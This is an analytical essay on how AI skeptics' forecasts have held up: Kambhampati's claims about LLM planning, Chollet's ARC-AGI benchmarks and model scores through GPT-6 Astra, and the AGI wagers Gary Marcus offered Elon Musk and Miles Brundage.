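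The group examined GPT-4 more closely in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4's average success rate across all problem types was only about 12%. By comparison, 39 of 50 people (78%) solved a Blocksworld problem picked at random from the same set.

The most informative test was Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the rules of Blocksworld but changes the words. "Pick up" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast", and an empty hand becomes "harmony". The prompt still states every rule, so the two versions are equally easy for a conventional planning program. Drew McDermott had introduced such renaming to a planning competition in 1998 to check that the competing programs were general. Without a worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 210 of the 600 ordinary problems but only one Mystery problem.

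This is strong evidence that GPT-4 relied on familiar words. Misleading names might confuse people too, and people were tested only on the ordinary version. But GPT-4 also solved none of the problems when the new names were random strings, which don't suggest anything misleading. In a later test by the group, the prompt included a translation back into ordinary Blocksworld, and GPT-4 still solved only 10%.

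In an essay for Communications of the ACM, Kambhampati also argued that when a person who knows the answer keeps prompting a model until it gets it right, the person deserves the credit. His objection applies to GPT-4's second attempt at LeCun's gear puzzle.

### What the 2024 paper claimed

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues made the best-known version of the claim in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), where they argued that "auto-regressive LLMs cannot, by themselves, do planning or self-verification".

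One reason Kambhampati and his colleagues gave was that an LLM takes the same time to produce each token however hard the question is. They thought it therefore could not be doing principled reasoning, and suspected that it was retrieving something similar to a plan it had seen. In a footnote, they responded to the possible objection that a model could write out intermediate steps by saying that this changes the nature of the prompt or the training.

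Another reason Kambhampati and colleagues gave was that LLMs seemed no better at checking answers than at producing them. They had asked GPT-4 to color the points of a network so that no two connected points had the same color. GPT-4 did worse when it criticized its own answers, because it failed to recognize correct ones and moved on to wrong ones. However, they allowed that criticism might become more useful if developers trained LLMs on corrections as well as on correct data.

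They proposed a system called LLM-Modulo, which works in a loop:

1. The LLM proposes a plan.
2. Other programs check it against a formal description of the problem.
3. If they find a fault, they report it in a new prompt and the LLM tries again.
4. The loop ends when every checker accepts the plan.

Any plan that passes is correct, provided the description is correct. But the system can't find a plan that the LLM never proposes. In the 2023 tests, Valmeekam and colleagues took 50 problems of each type that GPT-4 had failed and gave it up to 15 rounds of feedback from VAL on each. It then solved 82% of the Blocksworld problems and 70% of the package-delivery problems. Including the problems it had solved at the first attempt, this implies a total of about 88% for ordinary Blocksworld. In Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 solved only 10% with feedback, so feedback didn't help much where the model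 did poorly to begin with.

### The first reasoning model

In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024), Kambhampati's group tested OpenAI's o1-preview a week after its release. "LRM" stands for large reasoning model. The table shows how many of 600 problems each system solved without being shown worked examples. Llama 3.1 405B was the best of the ordinary LLMs, and Fast Downward is a conventional planning program.

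| System | Ordinary Blocksworld | Mystery | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 | not reported |
| o1-preview | 587 (97.8%) | 317 (52.8%) | 224 (37.3%) |
| Fast Downward | 600 | 600 | 600 |

o1-preview solved 224 problems in which the names were random strings, and recalling familiar words can't explain that. Still, its score depended heavily on the names and on the number of steps required. It solved only 23.6% of 110 ordinary problems that had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 steps.

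The group also gave it 100 problems with impossible goals. It recognized 27 as impossible, gave an empty plan for 19 and wrote a full plan for the other 54. It cost $42.12 per 100 problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward took about a quarter of a second per problem on a personal computer.

A follow-up the next month, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), found a similar pattern in package delivery, where o1-preview solved 94% of the ordinary problems and 52% of the renamed ones. Pairing o1 models with a checker improved their results further.

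### Tests against classical planners

Later models also struggled with unfamiliar names unless developers had trained them to reason. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model without that training, solved 92% of the ordinary problems in one Blocksworld set but 18% of the Mystery versions, according to *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026). QwQ-32B, a fairly small reasoning model, did very well on both, though it typically wrote 15,000 to 20,000 tokens to solve a Mystery problem.

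Performance still depended on the type of problem. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) reported that reasoning models did well on planning problems involving blocks and elevators but struggled in two domains where actions depended on each other in more complicated ways.

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against a general inability to plan. It compares LLMs with classical planners, including LAMA, a common baseline, and Scorpion Maidu, which won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition. The comparison used 360 new tasks in eight domains from that competition, including Blocksworld tasks with hundreds of blocks. Each LLM had one attempt per task and no tools, and the plan validator VAL checked its plan.

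| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Some of the valid plans had more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 found one with 1,729. Gemini 3 Pro solved 26 of 45 tasks in which robots paint floor tiles in a pattern, more than any of the classical planners. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) had left out such tasks because no existing method made real progress on them.

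Recognizing familiar domains doesn't seem to explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's success. Its written reasoning showed that it often recognized four of the eight domains from their structure, even with random names, so it might have been recalling similar problems. But renaming reduced the number of tasks it solved by seven in those domains and by seven in the other four.

The LLMs' results were uneven across domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks in a domain about collecting spanners, where Scorpion Maidu solved 30, but only 16 of 45 in a domain about coordinating planetary rovers, where Scorpion Maidu solved 31.

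The classical planners also had far less computing power. They ran on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory and a 30-minute limit, while DeepSeek-R1 alone needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory. The researchers accepted any valid plan, whatever its length, and they say classical planners still have a decisive advantage at finding the shortest one.

Other tests suggest that some planning skills have improved less. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel et al., 2026) tested models, including reasoning models, on parts of the planning process, such as identifying which actions are possible in a given state. With a few exceptions, the models scored below 65%.

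Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave the same questions to 11 open models. Larger model size and longer reasoning helped with tracking what each action changes, but not much with working out whether a situation can ever arise or which facts every successful plan must make true along the way. The largest model had only 27 billion parameters, so the leading models may do better, but o1-preview's trouble with impossible goals looks like the same weakness. A model can often find a valid plan despite this weakness, so these results are compatible with Gemini's.

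### How Kambhampati explains reasoning models

Kambhampati still says ordinary LLMs cannot plan, but he puts reasoning models in a separate category. In 2024 his group called ordinary LLMs "approximate retrievers" and o1 an "approximate reasoner". *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference in more detail. A program checks the model's final answers during reinforcement learning, and he describes this training as "compiling the signal from the verifier into the model parameters". On this account, developers run LLM-Modulo's checker while training the model instead of while people use it.

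He does not accept that the text a model writes before its answer is a record of reasoning. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) reported that he calls such text "mumblings". His group trained small models to solve mazes, using examples that included the steps of a standard search method. Models trained on examples with steps taken from a different maze solved new mazes about as well or better. A model trained on complicated mazes failed on trivial ones with no walls in the way, often after writing an extremely long answer.

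The experiments give good reason not to trust an answer just because the steps before it look sensible. They are weaker evidence about what happens inside a leading model, because the group trained its maze models from scratch on a single narrow task. A plan can also be valid even if the text before it is nonsense.

### Architecture or reliability?

It is debatable whether the 2024 claim covers reasoning models. One reason to exclude them is that Kambhampati had said beforehand that step-by-step training would change the situation and that training on corrections might help. But he made the claim about autoregressive LLMs in general, and reasoning models are autoregressive. His 2025 paper describes them as LLMs with further training. Gemini also had no outside checker in the 2025 comparison, so it was planning by itself in the ordinary sense.

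It is fair to reject the claim if an LLM without tools solves new problems about as often as a standard planner, even when the names in the problems are meaningless. Gemini 3 Pro, a 2025 model, met this standard by solving 203 tasks, while the planner LAMA solved 204.

| System | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LLMs | Cannot plan by themselves | Held so far |
| Reasoning models | Cannot plan by themselves | Failed |
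| LLMs paired with a sound checker | Can help produce correct plans | Held |

The overall verdict on the claim about autoregressive LLMs is therefore "narrowed". The claim has held for ordinary LLMs partly because few people still try to refute it now that leading developers concentrate on reasoning models.

The argument about architecture was wrong, or at least incomplete. Reasoning models, like ordinary LLMs, spend a fixed amount of computation on each token, but they can spend more on a hard problem by writing more tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote more tokens when the names were random, sometimes reaching its limit of about 65,000. Ordinary LLMs mainly lacked the right training.

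His argument about reliability has held up much better. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 115 of the 360 ordinary tasks and Scorpion Maidu failed 126, but a classical planner that can't solve a problem normally runs out of time or memory, while an LLM may present a plan that doesn't work as correct. Anyone using an LLM to control a robot would still want a checker. These failures don't show that the model can't plan, just as people can plan even though 11 of the 50 in the 2023 study failed their Blocksworld problem.

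A checker works only if somebody has written a formal description of the problem. Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026), in *Planning in the LLM Era*, report that researchers are increasingly asking LLMs to write a planning program for a whole family of problems. People can then verify the program once and run it with little further use of the LLM. The model also received the rules in all the tests above, whereas a player has to discover them in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

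## The ARC puzzles: how long each version lasted

François Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles test whether a system can work out unfamiliar rules for itself. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. By this definition, a chess program that needed millions of practice games and can't learn checkers has little intelligence, even if it beats every human at chess.

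His definition compares systems over a range of tasks and accounts for how much those tasks differ from anything the system has met before. It also accounts for what the system knew at the start (its priors) and how much practice it had (its experience). If two systems become equally good at the same new tasks, the more intelligent one knew less at the start and practiced less. If the definition ignored priors and experience, developers could "buy" skill with unlimited training data, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI*. Chollet set up ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, with Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier.

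*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) praises the definition but doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the benchmark might measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. The second worry matters more here because it would limit what anyone can conclude from a high or low score.

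### How a puzzle works

Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are supposed to require only basic ideas that small children have, such as objects, counting and symmetry.

One of the easier puzzles uses grids of three rows and three columns. Each row of the input has one gray cell and two black ones, and the solver sees examples like this:

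| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Top row | black, black, gray | green, green, green |
| Middle row | black, gray, black | yellow, yellow, yellow |
| Bottom row | gray, black, black | red, red, red |

The position of the gray cell determines the color of the whole row. If the gray cells in the new grid are on the right, on the left and in the middle, the answer is a green row, a red row and a yellow row, in that order.

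*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) uses this puzzle to show that the examples don't fully determine the rule. Another researcher's program extends the puzzle to wider grids by dividing each row into three regions. This fits the examples, but a solver would have little reason to think of it. The correct answer is therefore the one the designer had in mind, which people may guess more easily than machines do.

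### What Chollet predicted

In the 2019 paper, Chollet wrote that ARC did not appear to be approachable by any existing machine learning technique, including deep learning. This was an accurate description of the methods of the time.

Chollet made a forecast on June 11, 2024, the day he and Knoop launched a competition with over $1 million in prizes. In *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him about the biggest model scoring 80% within a year. Chollet was "pretty skeptical" that an LLM would do so, though he said it could happen. He added that the model's method would matter, since training on millions of similar puzzles would still be memorization. When Patel asked whether 80% would mean that AI was on track for AGI, Chollet answered "Quite possibly, yes", provided that nobody had trained the model to anticipate the test.

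Chollet thought LLMs stored a huge number of small programs and could fetch the right one for a familiar problem, but could not put together a new one for a new problem. In his view, more data would make them more skilled but not more intelligent. For example, he said LLMs could decode a message whose letters had been shifted by three or five places, which are common choices online, but not one shifted by nine.

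Chollet was therefore predicting only that scaled-up LLMs would not solve ARC. Jack Cole had already built a small language model that scored 35%. Cole trained it on millions of generated puzzles and then trained it a little more on each test puzzle before it answered. Chollet disliked the first step but found the second fascinating, because the model was learning on the spot. Knoop, not Chollet, expected ARC to take years.

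Patel said his friends in AI expected developers to use reinforcement learning to add deliberate reasoning to LLMs within a couple of years, and thought this would be fairly straightforward. Chollet replied that this was the "very hard and unobvious part". He expected the solution to be mainly a program that searches through other programs, with deep learning guiding the search. OpenAI released its first reasoning model three months after this exchange.

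### Version 1: from 2019 to o3

The scores below come from different sets of version 1 puzzles, some public and some private, so small differences between them mean little.

| Date | System | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | Answered directly | 0% |
| 2020 | Competition winner | Searched combinations of hand-written operations | About 20% |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | Answered directly | 5% |
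| June 2024 | GPT-4o, with Ryan Greenblatt's software | Wrote thousands of programs per puzzle | 50% |
| September 2024 onwards | o1-preview and o1 | Reasoned before answering | At most 32% |
| Late 2024 | Best competition result | Trained further on each test puzzle | 53.5% |
| December 2024 | o3, cheaper setting | Reasoned, six attempts per puzzle | 75.7% |
| December 2024 | o3, expensive setting | Reasoned, 1,024 attempts per puzzle | 87.5% |

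During the June interview, Patel mentioned that two friends, Ryan and Buck, had scored 25% on the public puzzles the night before using Claude Opus. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, doubled that score within days using GPT-4o. He had the model write about 8,000 short Python programs for each puzzle, ran them on the example grids and kept those that gave the right outputs.

Greenblatt's result partly supports Chollet, because GPT-4o did very badly until ordinary software could test its suggestions, and Chollet had recommended roughly this kind of hybrid. He had also told Patel that using a code interpreter was legitimate. But GPT-4o wrote correct programs for puzzles where Chollet had thought it couldn't, though it usually needed many tries. The main doubt is that GPT-4o may have already seen some of the public puzzles, which were on the internet. Jeremy Berman's similar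 method, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 53%, the best score before o3 according to Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*.

o3 was OpenAI's second major reasoning model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), which Chollet wrote, announced its results on December 20, 2024. The expensive setting passed the 80% mark about six months after he had doubted that an LLM would do it within a year. It also passed the human average, which he had put at about 85%. That figure came from people who do small online jobs on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and Patel doubted that they were typical.

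o3 was much less impressive on cost. A person would solve a puzzle for about $5, whereas o3 cost roughly $27 at the cheaper setting and $4,560 at the expensive one. (These are ARC Prize's later estimates, based on the price of a similar model.) A survey of all three versions, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), found that systems with similar accuracy can differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000. For someone who defines intelligence as efficiency, that is a serious qualification.

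### How Chollet explained o3

Chollet called o3 a genuine breakthrough and said it could adapt to tasks it had never encountered. He also said it confirmed that scaling up the old models was not enough. He speculated that o3 searched through many possible chains of thought, with another model judging which were promising. He regarded each chain of thought as a program written in ordinary language, so he saw o3 as a form of the program search he had been recommending. He admitted that he had previously had in mind programs that a computer could actually run.

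The published token counts are consistent with a simpler explanation, that o3 is an LLM that reasons at length and tries each puzzle several times. At the cheaper setting, o3 used 33.5 million tokens for 100 puzzles with six attempts each, or about 56,000 tokens per attempt. At the expensive setting, it made 1,024 attempts per puzzle, again using about 56,000 tokens per attempt. The extra 12 percentage points therefore came from making more attempts of the same length. These figures don't rule out a search inside each attempt.

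It's also hard to see what result could count against Chollet's wider description, because if any chain of thought counts as a program, then every reasoning model does program search.

The other dispute was over training. OpenAI had trained the tested version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles (300 of 400). People take the test without such preparation, and ARC Prize had not tested an o3 without it, so outsiders could not tell how many points the training added. But those puzzles are meant for training, and the headline scores came from private ones. Chollet had told Patel before the test that some training on ARC-like material was fine and that he objected to training on tens of millions of examples. By that standard, 300 puzzles don't disqualify the result. However, OpenAI later confirmed that the o3 it released to the public was a different version.

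Chollet was right about models without reasoning. GPT-4 scored close to zero on version 1 and GPT-4o only 5%, although by mid-2024 the best LLMs scored about 95% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that even the newest LLMs without reasoning still did poorly on version 1 as of March 2026.

### Version 2: about 11 months

When Chollet announced o3's scores, he predicted that it might score under 30% on the next version, even with a lot of computing power. ARC Prize launched that version, ARC-AGI-2, on March 24, 2025. Its puzzles still used colored grids but required several steps or several rules at once. People took about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 30 for version 1.

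Chollet's forecast was right, and if anything too cautious. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* reported that o3 scored 1% to 2% on version 2. GPT-4.5 and Llama 4, large models without extended reasoning, scored 0%. The puzzles were somewhat harder than those in version 1, where o3 had scored 87.5%. Such a large drop suggests that its earlier success was more fragile than it looked.

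The low scores didn't last. The best entry in the 2025 competition, from a team at NVIDIA, scored 24% using a small model under strict computing limits. Commercial models had no such limits, and in February 2026 Google reported 84.6% for Gemini 3 Deep Think. That is just short of the 85% required for ARC Prize's grand prize, which no competition entry has reached.

The ARC Prize Foundation believes that developers had, deliberately or not, trained their models on enormous numbers of similar puzzles. A company can do this cheaply by having a model invent and solve puzzles, checking the answers with a program, and training the model on the reasoning that succeeded. *François Chollet*, Summify's summary of a talk by Chollet, also attributes the saturation of version 2 to such training loops.

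The foundation's evidence comes from a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC puzzles represent colors as numbers. The prompt didn't mention ARC or include the color code, yet the model correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning. This clearly shows that the model had learned from ARC data, but it is much weaker evidence that Google generated millions of new puzzles, because the model could have learned the code from the public puzzles, which have been online since 2019.

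Chollet made this objection in 2024, before any LLM had done well, when he told Patel that a high score wouldn't count if it came from training that covered the space of possible puzzles. The objection makes the version 2 results hard to interpret, because nobody outside the companies knows how much of the improvement came from that kind of training.

### Version 3: games without instructions

ARC Prize responded with a completely different test, ARC-AGI-3, which it launched on March 25, 2026. It consists of simple computer games on a 64-by-64 grid. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols. The player sees the grid, takes one action (pressing one of a few keys or clicking on a cell) and sees what changes. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. Later levels combine what the player learned on earlier ones.

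Scoring depends on how many actions a system needs. If people complete a level in h actions and the AI takes a, the AI's score for that level is

(h/a)²

with a limit on the credit for beating people. An AI that takes twice as many actions as people do gets 25%, and one that takes four times as many gets about 6%. ARC Prize stops an attempt at five times the human number. Harder levels count for more, and the final score is an average over all the games. A low score can therefore mean that a system failed or that it succeeded slowly.

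The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games. It had ten members of the public try each game and kept only the games that at least two of them completed. Every game is therefore solvable on a first try, but a typical person wouldn't necessarily finish them all. The human action count for each level comes only from people who completed that level, which makes the comparison harder for the AI.

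At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4% and GPT-5.4 0.2%. Chollet said at the time that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. By early September, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 30.2%, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). On September 3, ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

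### Why Astra has two scores

The two scores come from different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model in a test that controls what the model sees, remembers and can use. The standard harness discards the model's private reasoning after every move and keeps only the notes the model writes for itself. If the model works out what a button does but doesn't write it down, it has to work it out again.

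The other harness uses memory features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations so they still fit. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results and total costs for each reasoning setting. Four of the settings appear here, with costs rounded.

| Reasoning setting | Score, standard harness | Score, OpenAI's memory features | Cost, standard harness | Cost, OpenAI's memory features |
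|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Astra's score varied a lot with the standard harness, but when its memory was kept intact, it did extremely well at every setting and at a lower cost. It could evidently work out nearly all the games, and most of its failures came from losing track of what it had already learned.

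ARC Prize has good reasons to keep the standard harness. It tests every company's model the same way, and the foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to cope with it. But the human players, unlike models in this harness, could remember their thoughts from one move to the next, so the 99.9% result is arguably the fairer comparison with people.

OpenAI's use of memory features also seems consistent with the foundation's earlier warning about harnesses. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University had built a harness after studying three of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one other game but stayed at 0% on another. That harness included some human knowledge of the games. OpenAI's memory features are for general use, so they don't include instructions for playing them.

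The cheaper run, which scored 99.9%, still cost about $340 per game, assuming it covered the 55 games in the set. By comparison, ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

### The prediction about action efficiency

Before launching the games, ARC Prize expected that humans and AI would continue to differ in how many actions they needed. It thought that even an AI that could complete a game might need to explore much more than a person.

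Astra's results contradicted the foundation's expectation within six months. With OpenAI's memory features and the maximum reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation now says its expectation still holds for brute-force methods, but that leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game.

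The action count measures learning within a game but leaves out most of Astra's experience, the huge amount of text and practice used to train it. A strict reader of Chollet's 2019 definition could object to that. People also bring years of experience to the test, often including video games, and there is no agreed way to add up either total. ARC Prize chose to count actions before it knew who would win, so Astra's result should be accepted on that measure.

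A more serious doubt is whether OpenAI trained Astra on similar games. ARC Prize made the private games quite different from the public ones to reduce the benefit of such training. But games with clear wins and losses suit reinforcement learning, and OpenAI has disclosed little about how it built the model.

### Whether models find the intended rule

Mitchell's research group has asked whether models that solve ARC puzzles understand the rules behind them. In 2023 it introduced ConceptARC, a set of similar puzzles organized around simple concepts. In later tests on those puzzles, the group found that a model's score can overstate or understate its understanding. Some models gave the right answer by relying on an accidental pattern, while others described a plausible rule but made a mistake in applying it.

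*PotARCin*, from September 2026, extends this work. A person who has understood a puzzle's rule should be able to use it in several ways, so Beger and colleagues set five tasks for each of the 400 public training puzzles in version 1:

- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge whether five new pairs of grids follow it
- invent a new pair that follows it
- repair a pair that breaks it
- work backwards from an output grid to a possible input

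Five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved between 63% and 89% of the puzzles in the ordinary way, but they passed all five extra tasks on only 21% to 58% of them. On 50 new puzzles made to prevent leaks, no model passed all five tasks more than 8% of the time.

Part of this drop comes from requiring a model to get all five tasks right. A model that got each task right 85% of the time, independently, would get all five right only 44% of the time. The models did better than this calculation predicts, because puzzles that were easy in one task tended to be easy in the others.

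The group looked at cases where a model had written a correct program for the rule but then got another task wrong. On the public puzzles, the wrong answer agreed with the model's own program only 21.1% of the time, so the model had usually stated the right rule and then not followed it.

This is good evidence that the models were unreliable, but less clear evidence that they lacked understanding. In one experiment, the group retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed all five tasks. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given the five different tasks once each, and in 20.2% when given one task five times. Repeating a single task would therefore have exposed most of the failures.

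The study also has no human scores for comparison. People, too, sometimes state a rule correctly and then misapply it, but nobody tested how often they would on these five tasks. For the new puzzles, the group checked only that at least one of two or three colleagues could solve each one in the ordinary way. The models mostly ran at low reasoning settings, and all of them are older than Astra. Mitchell's group has shown that a model can score high on version 1 with a patchy grasp of the rules, but it isn't yet clear how much patchier that grasp is than a person's.

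### How long the versions lasted

One can measure a version's lifetime from its release to the first score of about 85%, the mark for the grand prize.

| Version | Released | Early score | First score of about 85% | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | November 2019 | 0% (GPT-3) | o3, December 2024 | 5 years and 1 month |
| 2 | March 2025 | 1–2% (o3) | Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026 | About 11 months |
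| 3, OpenAI's memory features | March 2026 | Not tested | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Just over 5 months |
| 3, standard harness | March 2026 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | Not reached when Astra scored 62.7% | Over 5 months |

The lifetimes probably exaggerate how much AI progress sped up. Few researchers had heard of version 1 for most of its life, whereas every major developer knew about version 3. Beating version 1 also required reasoning models, and it lasted only three months after OpenAI released the first one in September 2024.

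The benchmark has failed as a barrier to LLM-based systems, but it worked much better as a measuring instrument. Scores stayed near zero while ordinary LLMs were doing extremely well on other tests, then rose sharply when reasoning models appeared. ARC Prize had always said that a high score wouldn't prove that a system was AGI.

Chollet's specific predictions have a mixed record:

| Prediction | Made | Verdict |
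|---|---|---|
| An LLM probably won't score 80% on version 1 within a year | June 2024 | Failed |
| o3 may score under 30% on version 2 | December 2024 | Held |
| Scaling up deep learning will not lead to AGI | June 2024 | Held so far |
| In five years there will be more software engineers, not fewer | June 2024 | Not due until June 2029 |

He had told Patel that AI would need a different type of model because LLMs are curves fitted to data and can't generalize far beyond it. He could say that o3 wasn't an LLM in the sense he meant, since it adapted to each puzzle while answering, but his argument applies to reasoning models too, because they are still neural networks fitted to data. The foundation's own 2026 paper describes them as LLM-based systems with some ability to adapt to new problems.

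The verdict on the theory is therefore "narrowed". Chollet was right that making LLMs bigger wouldn't be enough to solve ARC, which many people in the industry disputed at the time. But his claim that the remaining step needed a different type of model was wrong, or at least nobody has shown it to be true.

While playing, Astra invented a compact code for its notes, which recorded where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product was building explicit symbolic models of the world, as he had urged for nearly a decade. He is right that symbols turned out to be useful. But as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, a neural network learned to write them, rather than engineers building in a separate symbolic system.

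### What Chollet thinks now

In June 2024 Chollet called LLMs an "off-ramp" on the path to AGI and said OpenAI had set progress back by perhaps five to ten years. Pixel Magazine reported that in September 2026, after Astra's results, he said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and moved his AGI forecast earlier. He had said in advance that a rapid rise on version 3 would be real progress, and he accepted the result.

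He doesn't appear to think that AGI has arrived, though. In its analysis of Astra, which he reviewed before publication, ARC Prize says it isn't claiming this. It notes that the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals, unlike most of the real world. Marcus agrees that the result is impressive but not proof of AGI, and he expects Astra to have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks.

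Chollet wrote in 2024 that people would know AGI had arrived when it became impossible to create tasks that are easy for regular humans but hard for AI. ARC Prize is now considering benchmarks for open-ended innovation and for AI that improves itself, neither of which is easy for regular humans. If ARC Prize can't also find a new task that most people can do and the best models can't, Chollet will have to accept that AGI is here or change his test.

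## Wagers: what skeptics staked, and how the bets stand

A bet supplies much of what a public remark leaves out. The two sides have to agree on a deadline and on what counts as success, and the loser pays. The odds also give a rough idea of how confident each side must be. A bettor breaks even, on average, when their chance of winning is

stake / (stake + winnings)

Someone who puts up $300 to win $100 needs to be at least 75% sure of winning, but a person who is 99% sure would take the same bet.

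### Marcus's offers to Elon Musk

In May 2022 Elon Musk said he expected AGI by 2029. The next day Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered to bet him $100,000. He predicted that in 2029 AI would still be unable to:

1. watch a film and say accurately what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motivations
2. read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text
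3. work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen
4. reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description or by talking to a non-expert, without gluing together existing libraries
5. take arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature and convert them into a form that a computer can check

Musk would win if AI could do at least three of these. In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system had to do them. That makes the test harder for AI, though the letter had already said the point was to test the "general" in AGI.

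The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched the offer, and other people soon raised the total to $500,000. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) reported that the futurist Kevin Kelly had offered to host the bet on the Long Now Foundation's website. Musk did not reply.

In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet him $1 million that he was wrong. Marcus's *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* reports that an investor, Damion Hankejh, raised the offer to $10 million. Musk again did not respond, even when the *Wall Street Journal* asked his staff about it. In August 2026 he predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus offered another $1 million bet and got no answer.

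These offers are fairly weak evidence of how sure Marcus was, because he didn't expect to have to pay. A reader had set up a prediction market on whether Musk would accept the 2024 bet, and in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh* Marcus agreed with the 93% who thought Musk would not. Musk's silence is even weaker evidence of his own confidence, since he is rich enough to ignore a bet he expects to win.

The 2022 bet might have been a good one for Musk. At equal stakes he needed a 50% chance of winning, and in October 2024 forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 96% chance that AI would do more than two of the five tasks before 2030. They gave 88% for the code and 83% for the proofs. Cooking stood at only 26% in July 2025 on Metaculus' *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook*. Marcus's five predictions don't come due until 2029, so the verdict on all of them is "held so far", but the one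 about proofs is already at serious risk of failing.

### The bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage

In December 2024, Marcus found an opponent in Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October after six years there. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they chose ten tasks. If AI systems can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage picks. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus picks.

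Brundage is risking $20,000 to win $2,000, so he breaks even if his chance of winning is 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. Marcus breaks even at about 9%. They later added a note telling readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. The note is right, because anyone who thought Marcus had at least a 9% chance of winning should have been willing to take his side.

They also pledged to donate the same amounts whoever wins, so the result decides only who chooses the charities for the full $22,000. The break-even figures still make sense if each man would have given that much to charity anyway. If not, making the bet costs Brundage $20,000 whether he wins or loses.

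A panel of judges, chosen by mutual agreement, will decide the result and has broad discretion. Three of the terms matter a lot:

- The question is whether a task is technically feasible at a modest cost, for example $1 million of computing and 10 person-weeks of work. A task can count even if nobody has bothered to do it.
- Ten completely separate systems won't do, but developers may tailor a system somewhat to each task.
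- Physical tasks are excluded, so the cook from 2022 is gone. The other four tasks from that list remain.

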